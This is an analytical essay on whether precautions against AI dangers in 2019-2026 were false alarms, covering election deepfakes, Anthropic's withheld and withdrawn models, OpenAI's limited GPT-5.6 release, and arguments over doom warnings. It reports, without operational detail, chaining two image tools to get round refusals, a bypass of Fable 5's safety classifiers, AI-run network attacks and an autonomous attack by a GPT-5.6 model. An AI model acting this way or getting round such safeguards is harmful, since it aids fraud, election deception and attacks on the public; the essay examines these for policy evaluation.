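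Comparing countries helps less. The robocall ruling and the state laws applied only in the United States, so if they had prevented most AI fakes, fakes should have been rarer there than in Britain. The Turing researchers found they were more common there. But the United States is larger and its elections attract more foreign interference, so this doesn't show that the American rules were useless. The companies' own limits often applied in many countries at once, which makes their effect hard to detect by comparing countries, as with the shared software patches that may have protected Italy from Y2K.

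The danger to election results in 2024 was probably smaller than feared, and the precautions explain only a modest part of the quiet outcome. That conclusion does not cover the liar's dividend, researchers' term for the advantage politicians gain from being able to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, which a count of fakes cannot measure. The warnings may also have done harm. *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight Institute essay on AI and elections, raises the possibility that alarmist talk reduces people's trust in democracy.

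### The elections of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 elections, CETaS found more sophisticated fakes, along with financial scams and attempts to discourage people from voting. Some political parties were also misusing AI tools. Researchers also described attempts to plant false information in the data that chatbots rely on.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a stronger test, because campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of less than about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the ads. Some ads showed a lifelike imitation of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, saying things he never said.

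Several safeguards had weakened by the 2026 US midterms. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular AI tools that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and October. Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about voting, but every tool that the researchers asked for fake images, audio or video produced something convincing. The fakes included a person stuffing a drop box with postal ballots and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

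One of these tests exposed a weakness in precautions that each company designs alone. When the researchers asked Runway, an image and video tool, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, the picture it made showed ordinary letters instead. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which changed the letters to ballots.

Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily across the country. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) and *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (CNA, 2026) both reported that the advertisements had not swayed the elections, despite earlier fears. Experts told CNA that the real harm may have been deeper division and less trust.

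This is better evidence than the quiet 2024 elections, because voters saw many more AI fakes and had less protection from them. It has two weaknesses. First, a party's advertisements can gain votes even in an election it loses, because it might otherwise have lost by more. If the fakes moved 1% of voters in a race that Talarico won by a larger margin, he would have won with or without them. Second, a campaign advertisement usually names its sponsor, whereas many of the warnings were about anonymous fakes and foreign operations.

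In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitoring had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 false stories in news outlets around the world. Editors had already published the stories when the operation was stopped. The operation was close to what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2.

### What became of the precautions

The Munich accord covered the 2024 elections. In April 2026 Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was urging platforms to renew their commitments, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

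By October 2026, Google and Meta had relaxed the limits on their image generators, while ChatGPT had become stricter. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta's tool produced a fake presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT answered similar requests with cartoons. The tests do not show why Google and Meta relaxed their limits. The quiet elections of 2024 may have made the limits seem unnecessary, but competition to offer a more useful product would explain the change equally well.

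States kept legislating after the 2024 elections, so lawmakers evidently had not dismissed the danger as imaginary. By March 2026, 28 states had laws on AI in political advertisements, The Express Tribune (2026) reports.

Courts were a bigger obstacle, at least in California. In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of a new state law against deceptive election deepfakes, about two weeks after the governor signed it, so the law did almost nothing to keep that November's election quiet. In August 2025 the judge struck the law down for violating the right to free speech. He also struck down a second law, which required large platforms to remove or label such material, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post. These legal objections would have applied even if deepfakes had caused serious harm in 2024, so the rulings are not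 evidence that a false alarm had discredited the precautions.

Disclosure laws are easier to defend in court, but most of the AI advertisements identified in the midterms were unlabelled. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 AI advertisements by early September, and 69% carried no notice that AI had been used. The true share is probably higher, because the project found advertisements partly by searching for those notices. No federal rule required them, and Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute much of the missing disclosure to the patchwork of state laws. Sarah Kreps, who had tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, told The American Prospect that legislators were likely to end up "addressing yesterday's problems".

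## AI companies' precautions against unconfirmed dangers in 2025 and 2026

Kreps feared that lawmakers would act too late. In May 2025 Anthropic, the AI company Clark had joined, risked acting too early when it added safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, against a danger it had not confirmed. In 2026 the company held back a later model, the US government forced it to withdraw two more, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. By then tests had confirmed much of what the models could do, but not how much harm people would do with them.

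### The protections on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, bases a model's protections on its abilities. Until 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy requires ASL-3 when a model crosses a capability threshold, or when the company cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it.

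Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had ruled out the need for ASL-3 in its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required it. It activated ASL-3 anyway to develop and test the protections before depending on them. OpenAI's staff had also wanted practice when they delayed GPT-2. Anthropic was open about its uncertainty and said it might remove the protections if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding.

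There was some evidence of danger. TIME reported that safety evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticises Anthropic for doing too little.

Users were most likely to notice ASL-3 through its classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers as they pass and block those that would help with such weapons. The classifiers target extended, step-by-step help, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them.

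More than 100 security controls protected Opus 4's weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers. For example, if the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying them out would take about nine days, which gives staff time to notice. The controls also protect against ordinary theft, so they have some value even if Opus 4 could never have helped anyone build a weapon.

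The announcement calls the extra computing "moderate" and says the classifiers may occasionally block harmless questions, but it gives no figure for either. Without a refusal rate, outsiders can't weigh the burden on a biology student or a vaccine laboratory against the benefit.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but left it under a lower safety level, ASL-2. Sonnet 4 is a poor comparison group for Opus 4, because the company presumably chose that level after judging the model less dangerous.

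### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, and it wanted the owners of important software to fix the flaws first. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

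It was uncertain whether Opus 4 had the capability that worried Anthropic, whereas the company had seen Mythos's capability and could point to flaws that software makers had since fixed. But Anthropic could not know how often criminals would succeed with such a model, or how soon they would get one from somebody else.

Outside tests supported the claim about capability. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview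 would succeed against a well-defended target.

Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reported that a newer version had completed both by May. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that such abilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded the faster trend.

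### What the delay bought

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Some asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The update was early, since the usual deadline for a repair is 90 days, but it showed that holding back a model improves security only as quickly as people can fix the flaws it finds.

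Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, later checked Anthropic's public ledger. He found that after about five months it listed 202 fixed flaws out of the 26,153 that Anthropic said its models had found (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Fewer than one in ten of the 26,153 had reached a maintainer. Anthropic reported 421 fixes on its dashboard, a total Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger. These counts leave out flaws that partners found in their own products.

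Garrity also found that the AI overstated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both had rated, the AI called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3% that. He doubts Anthropic's statement that 91.4% of findings are genuine, because the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. But those 247 are only 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure. The share could grow, because most of the other entries are still waiting for a fix.

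### The charge of marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing for its Mythos model (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Critics had said much the same of OpenAI in 2019. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that hardly any of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release details.

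Anthropic answers that details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and that the industry customarily waits to publish them. This is a good reason to withhold details of particular flaws, but Garrity found that the public ledger had gone about three months without an update, which this reason doesn't justify. Schneier's claim about other models fits badly with the British test and with Mozilla's tenfold increase, though the British test measured attacks on a network and Mozilla's figure compared Mythos with only one earlier model.

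The restriction also had independent defenders, including the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote in the title of his post on the day of the announcement that it "sounds necessary to me" (Willison (2026)). A warning can bring a company publicity and still be correct, so the better test of the warning is what attackers did.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which covers the first half of the year, compared 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI against records of real attacks. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% rate for all newly published flaws. They had used one of the 126 published flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic's project, while the general rate would predict about two. Garrity concluded that the danger had been overhyped but was not imaginary. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) similarly found that AI mostly strengthened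 existing methods of attack in those months.

These figures can't show what criminals would have done with Mythos in April. They cover flaws that defenders found first, and one would expect a low rate of attack whether the project worked or the danger was small. But somebody had repaired 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same flaws independently, and attackers presumably could too.

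### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers that blocked risky security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Shortly before, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Officials therefore had some reason to examine the new safeguards closely.

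Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Officials spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness.

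The evidence of danger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, several weaker models, including a competitor's, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, closing this gap prevented no harm, because an attacker could have got the same help from another model. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks this is also why the government could not sustain the ban.

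Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and on 12 June officials could not rule out that people who had found one gap would find a wider one. But Commerce Department testers later examined both the original and the improved safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the original safeguards were that strong, the withdrawal was probably a false alarm.

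Anthropic used the 19 days to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming, though Anthropic again gave no figure. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead, which limits the disruption to users. Losing both models for at least two weeks was a greater disruption, and it affected every user, including the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws.

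The company also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious such a bypass is. It would score

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it.

Judging by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first of these. If the scale had existed in June, the company and the officials could have argued about a score instead of whether to trust each other. Hendrix (2026) drew a similar lesson the day after the ban, arguing in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the country needed a more stable system of regulation.

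The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In October Anthropic gave security professionals wider access to its most capable models, with three tiers for different kinds of work.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the government's first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies received access on 26 June (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

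OpenAI's own tests gave mixed evidence of danger. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the most powerful version had found flaws in two web browsers and some components of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack by itself. That left it below the level OpenAI calls "Critical". On one benchmark, however, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text.

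OpenAI complied but said such reviews should not become the norm, because they keep the best tools from ordinary users and network defenders. It used the preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse without hindering legitimate work. The government cleared the model on 8 July, and OpenAI released it the next day, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026). Thirteen days is too short to repair much software, so the delay could help mainly by exposing faults in the safeguards.

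*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 4 August that one of the GPT-5.6 models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack some weeks earlier. The attack makes concern about the model's abilities hard to dismiss, but it does not show that the preview should have lasted longer. If the model acted without human direction, as "autonomous" suggests, restricting which customers could use it would not have addressed the cause.

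### Which results would tell a false alarm from an averted harm

For each precaution it is possible to name a result that would count on either side.

| Precaution | Evidence of a false alarm | Evidence of averted harm | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Opus 4 | In a controlled trial, novices with an unprotected model plan no better than novices with a search engine | Blocked requests traced to people with the intent and means to build a weapon | Anthropic, police |
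| Limited access to Mythos Preview | Criminals get equally capable models and serious attacks do not increase | Attackers try flaws that partners had already repaired, having found them independently | Security companies, Anthropic |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | The bypass gives no more help than public models do | Tests show that the original safeguards would have failed more widely | Government testers, Anthropic |
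| Preview of GPT-5.6 | The preview reveals no important fault | OpenAI fixes a fault that outsiders then try to use | OpenAI |

Only the Fable 5 row has a substantial answer so far, and most of it comes from Anthropic. For ASL-3, a count of blocked requests would not be enough, because it would not separate harmless users from dangerous ones. Meta's count of refused pictures has the same limitation.

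The data on Mythos should improve. VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June, nine days before the public could use GPT-5.6, which has safeguards and is roughly as skilled as Mythos. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger still have no recorded repair. If attacks on such flaws remain rare through the second half of 2026, the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic feared. A sharp rise would support the decision to give defenders a head start, but would also show that three months was not long enough. Among exploited flaws, the median time between publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026, which Garrity already sees as a worrying sign.

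The US government is well placed to collect the rest, since it now sees some models before the public does. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes incident reporting alongside tests of dangerous capabilities, which would at least record the harms that occur despite the tests. But the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for reviewing models in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

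In October, Adam Conner wrote in Lawfare that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, it could end tests like the British one, which provided the best outside evidence about Mythos.

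## Whether past false alarms have weakened support for AI safeguards

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Within two weeks several commentators had replied that the public had heard similar warnings before. The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, an opinion article by Marc Hyden, opens with the prediction, based on the Mayan calendar, that the world would end in 2012. If legislators and voters accept this reply, earlier false alarms have made AI safeguards less credible.

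### The argument from earlier alarms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) places fears about AI at the end of a century of failed prophecies. He recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that in 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. Later alarms were about Japan, China and terrorism. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One example is the claim in the early 1970s that the earth, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion.

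Y2K is a popular comparison. Smith (2026) makes it in the headline *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, and *Do I Worry about AI?* (Noll, 2026) lists the "Y2K crisis" among technologies and scares that "were to change everything".

Sharp (2026) adds in *Some of All Fears* that some of the same people keep raising the alarm. Amodei worked at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. In 2025 he warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. In September 2026 he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Sharp accepts that AI leaders may be sincere, but thinks they live in an echo chamber and have social and financial incentives. Others are more cynical. Pitcher (2026) argues in *AI alarmism is all too human* that the industry issues a warning whenever AI drops out of the news, because scare stories help bring in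 investment. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the danger of extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

The strongest version of this argument is about whom to trust. Most people can't inspect an AI model, so they have to judge warnings by the record and motives of the people who issue them. If the record is poor and the motives are mixed, they should stop deferring to those people and ask for evidence that others can check. That is much more defensible than saying AI must be safe because earlier fears were wrong. Sharp also gives reasons for doubt that don't depend on past false alarms, such as the human approval that a nuclear launch requires and the offline backups that banks keep.

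### How much a failed warning counts

What appears on a list of failed prophecies depends on who compiled it. Mueller's list and the CSIS examples leave out the warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol, which were right. The blog post *The doomers were right* disputes the assumption that history has always proved doomers wrong. Some entries are also doubtful. Noll's list includes the Internet and search engines, which did change a great deal. The prediction about the next European war was wrong about chemical weapons, which armies hardly used, but the war did kill tens of millions of people.

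Any list of past predictions of human extinction can contain only failed ones, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Mueller's examples can show how readily experts become overconfident, but they are very weak evidence of how often a species survives.

Some of the predicted harms may have failed to appear because people prevented them. Mueller cites with approval a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint helped prevent a nuclear war, Morgenthau was wrong to think nothing could be done, but his fear was not a false alarm and the example supports safeguards.

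In *New Initials, Old Issues*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2026) describes Y2K as a challenge that people successfully met, and points out that the programmer Robert Bemer published a calm warning about two-digit years as early as 1971. That description is fair to the repair of business software but gives too much credit to the long search for faulty chips. But Loeb suspects that warnings of extinction distract people from duller risks, such as banks and telephone networks coming to depend on AI in the name of efficiency. In his account, Y2K is a precedent for careful technical standards and has no bearing on whether AI will destroy the world.

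A different reply is that a warning can come too early without being wrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes this argument in an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug because it may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine each time. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

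Some invented numbers show who is right about what. Suppose the doctor starts with an 80% belief that a lethal dose lies somewhere between zero and 1,000 milligrams, with every point in that range equally likely, and a 20% belief that the drug is harmless throughout. After the patient survives 500 milligrams, the chance that 1,000 will kill is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%

The patient is right that the doctor's case has weakened, since the chance that the drug is dangerous at all has fallen from 80% to 67%. But the next 500 milligrams carry a 67% risk of death, up from 40% for the first 500.

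The drug example differs from AI because its range of doses ends at 1,000 milligrams. If the patient survives 900, the chance that the drug is dangerous drops to 29%, and if the patient survives 1,000, the doctor has to stop expecting danger. Nobody knows what the equivalent of 1,000 milligrams would be for AI, so a person can go on expecting danger from the next model indefinitely. Sharp reasonably criticizes "vague and unfalsifiable fears", but he is inconsistent when he also treats the same people's warnings as having already failed, since a fear that no result could refute can't have failed.

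Mueller has a similar complaint about percentages. If AI has not killed everyone in ten years, he writes, people who gave a 10% chance can say they were 90% right. Suppose an observer starts out undecided between a forecaster who says 10% and a sceptic who says zero. Ten quiet years should lower the observer's belief in the forecaster only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

So Mueller is right that the forecast is nearly untestable. For the same reason, a quiet decade would do almost nothing to vindicate him.

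Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to test. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gives a "maybe 20%" chance that AI will disrupt normal life within a year through death, war or something similar. One quiet year would lower the same observer's belief from 50% to 44%. If Shlegeris repeated the forecast every year and ten years passed quietly, without precautions having prevented the harm, that belief would fall to about 10%, and ordinary people would be right to stop listening.

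A date in a forecast's title can also lead people to dismiss the forecast too early. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario whose authors include Alexander. In one of its two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, mocks the scenario and notes that 2027 was about six weeks away. He also reports that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their median estimates were later. The killings in the scenario take place in mid-2030, so reaching the end of 2027 without a catastrophe would not refute it, although many people will probably say that it does.

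### Whether the people who warn gain from it

Alexander (2026) also answers the charge about motives in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no ties to a company, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI existed. Some people who warn about AI have acted against their own financial interest. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put about $2 million of his shares at risk by refusing to promise not to criticise it. Sceptics can have a financial interest too. Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic among the field's pioneers, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

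This answers Pitcher well but Sharp less well, because Sharp never claimed that AI leaders were lying. Amodei was worried before anyone had built a system that could justify the worry, which is evidence that he is sincere but not that he is right. The survey is more useful because most respondents have no commercial interest in AI, although they belong to the same profession and may share its mistakes.

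### The reasons officials gave for rejecting AI rules

If past false alarms have weakened support for AI safeguards, people who reject safeguards should cite those alarms among their reasons. A large test came in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost over $100 million.

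In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security, ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and might hold back innovation. He did not mention GPT-2, Y2K or any other failed warning, and he said he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

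Newsom could have cited past false alarms. Four months earlier, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, had catalogued extreme statements about AI and called the reaction a "technopanic". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers. But calling a danger hypothetical means nobody has demonstrated it yet, which is different from saying that earlier warnings failed. Newsom may also have had reasons he did not state, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill.

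On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His replacement order three days later described earlier AI policies as barriers to American innovation and leadership and called for systems free from "ideological bias", but it did not argue that AI warnings had proved false.

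David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has used that argument. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant the prediction that one company's model would improve itself rapidly and leave all the others behind. Instead, the leading models were performing at similar levels. That October he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect it from competitors. Axios reported in December 2026 that he had made the same charge against Amodei's plan for legislation. In the August post he cited a failed forecast, but his later statements are about motives and would apply even to a company whose forecasts had all come true.

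According to Hyden, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September 2026 and said that China was pleased by opposition to AI. Hyden himself starts from failed doomsday predictions, such as the one based on the Mayan calendar, and concludes that companies should regulate themselves. But he opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI because he thinks it would damage the economy, medicine and military technology and give China an advantage, and this argument doesn't depend on the failed predictions.

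| Decision or statement | Appeal to failed warnings | Appeal to competition, cost or China | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's veto, September 2024 | None | Could hold back innovation | Size is a poor guide to danger |
| Trump's repeal, January 2025 | None | Barriers to American leadership | Ideological bias |
| Sacks, August 2025 | Rapid take-off had not happened | Rival companies keep each other in check | None |
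| Sacks, October 2025 | None | Damage to start-ups | Regulatory capture |
| Trump, September 2026 | None, though he calls the danger a hoax | Opposition to AI pleases China | None |
| Hyden, September 2026 | Mayan calendar, climate predictions | Economy, medicine, defence, China | Companies can regulate themselves |

All of these examples mention competition and cost. Only two, a social media post and an opinion article, mention failed warnings, and the two official decisions do not. These few statements can't rule out that failed warnings had an unspoken influence, and an official who privately thinks AI warnings are silly will find it easier to put competition first. But the same administration made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, so doubts about predictions of catastrophe did not stop it from acting on a particular danger.

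### What became of low compute thresholds

Compute thresholds might have been the easiest precaution to discredit, because anyone can see that models above an old limit did no great harm. In his 2024 essay, Alexander describes critics who say that safety advocates must be oversensitive because they worried first about models trained with 10²³ operations, then about 10²⁴, and now about 10²⁵.

Critics may have embarrassed the people who proposed very low compute thresholds, but they do not seem to have dissuaded lawmakers from using them. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a threshold might miss dangerous small models, which is nearly the opposite of the critics' complaint. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act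 sets its threshold ten times lower.

A harmless model above a threshold is also weaker evidence against the threshold than critics suppose. Crossing a threshold normally triggers tests or reports, and someone who wants to test every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations expects most of them to pass. A proposal to ban such models is easier to discredit because it assumes they are too dangerous to use.

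### What the public thinks

American opinion shows little sign of warning fatigue. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026 found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it too slow. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

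Wennerberg, by contrast, concludes that very few ordinary people take the prophets of doom seriously. At a talk for a book critical of the technology industry, he asked why protesters against data centres had so little to do with people who fear extinction, and the audience laughed. He mainly blames the way the prophets communicate, since some mention extinction like a fun fact and others bury it under dry qualifications. One audience's reaction is weak evidence against a national poll, but the two are compatible, because someone may tell a pollster that she is somewhat concerned about human survival and still laugh at a forecast of doom next year.

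Public attention to the danger has also come and gone. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* noted that more than 30,000 people had once signed a letter demanding a pause in AI development, and that everyone had since moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. Six months later, extinction was back in the headlines. If the unfulfilled warnings of 2023 had permanently ended the public's belief in the danger, people should have taken the warnings of 2026 much less seriously.

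People can believe that an earlier alarm was false and still support the next precaution. Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, written shortly after OpenAI dismissed and rehired Sam Altman in late 2023, wants the country to concentrate on AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". The title treats Y2K as a false alarm, yet Noonan uses the response to it as a model of effort. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that the dangers of AI are real but argues that talk of doom may be counterproductive. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, notes that both men want governments to regulate AI and neither wants a ban. Doubting the worst forecasts is different from opposing safeguards, and a poll only about extinction would conflate the two.

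None of these surveys can show whether past false alarms weakened support for AI safeguards. Without the alarms over GPT-2 and Y2K, support for slowing AI might have been 75%, or it might have been the same. People who think AI is moving too fast also may not support a specific rule, and the polls followed weeks of alarming news. No published study appears to have tested whether reminding people of past false alarms reduces their support for AI rules.

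Such a study would be cheap. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group about GPT-2 or Y2K and a second about something unrelated, then describe a proposed rule to everyone and ask whether they support it. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in support from 64% to 59%, they would need roughly 1,500 people in each group, more than many national polls interview in total. A third group could hear about Y2K along with Loeb's case that the repairs worked. If support fell less in the third group than in the first, the preparedness paradox would account for some of the fall.

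Researchers should ask legislators and their staff the same questions, because the evidence of weaker preparation in France after 2009 came from ministries and budgets.

### Forecasts of AI progress that were too low

People who cite past false alarms seldom count the forecasts that predicted too little. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

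The errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They scored 94% by September.

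Company leaders had the most to gain from exaggerating, yet they predicted the speed of progress more accurately than disinterested forecasters did, which complicates the case against trusting insiders. The same evidence also weakens Sacks's verdict of August 2025. He may have been right that rival models were performing at similar levels, but people who took this to mean that progress would be slow were soon wrong.

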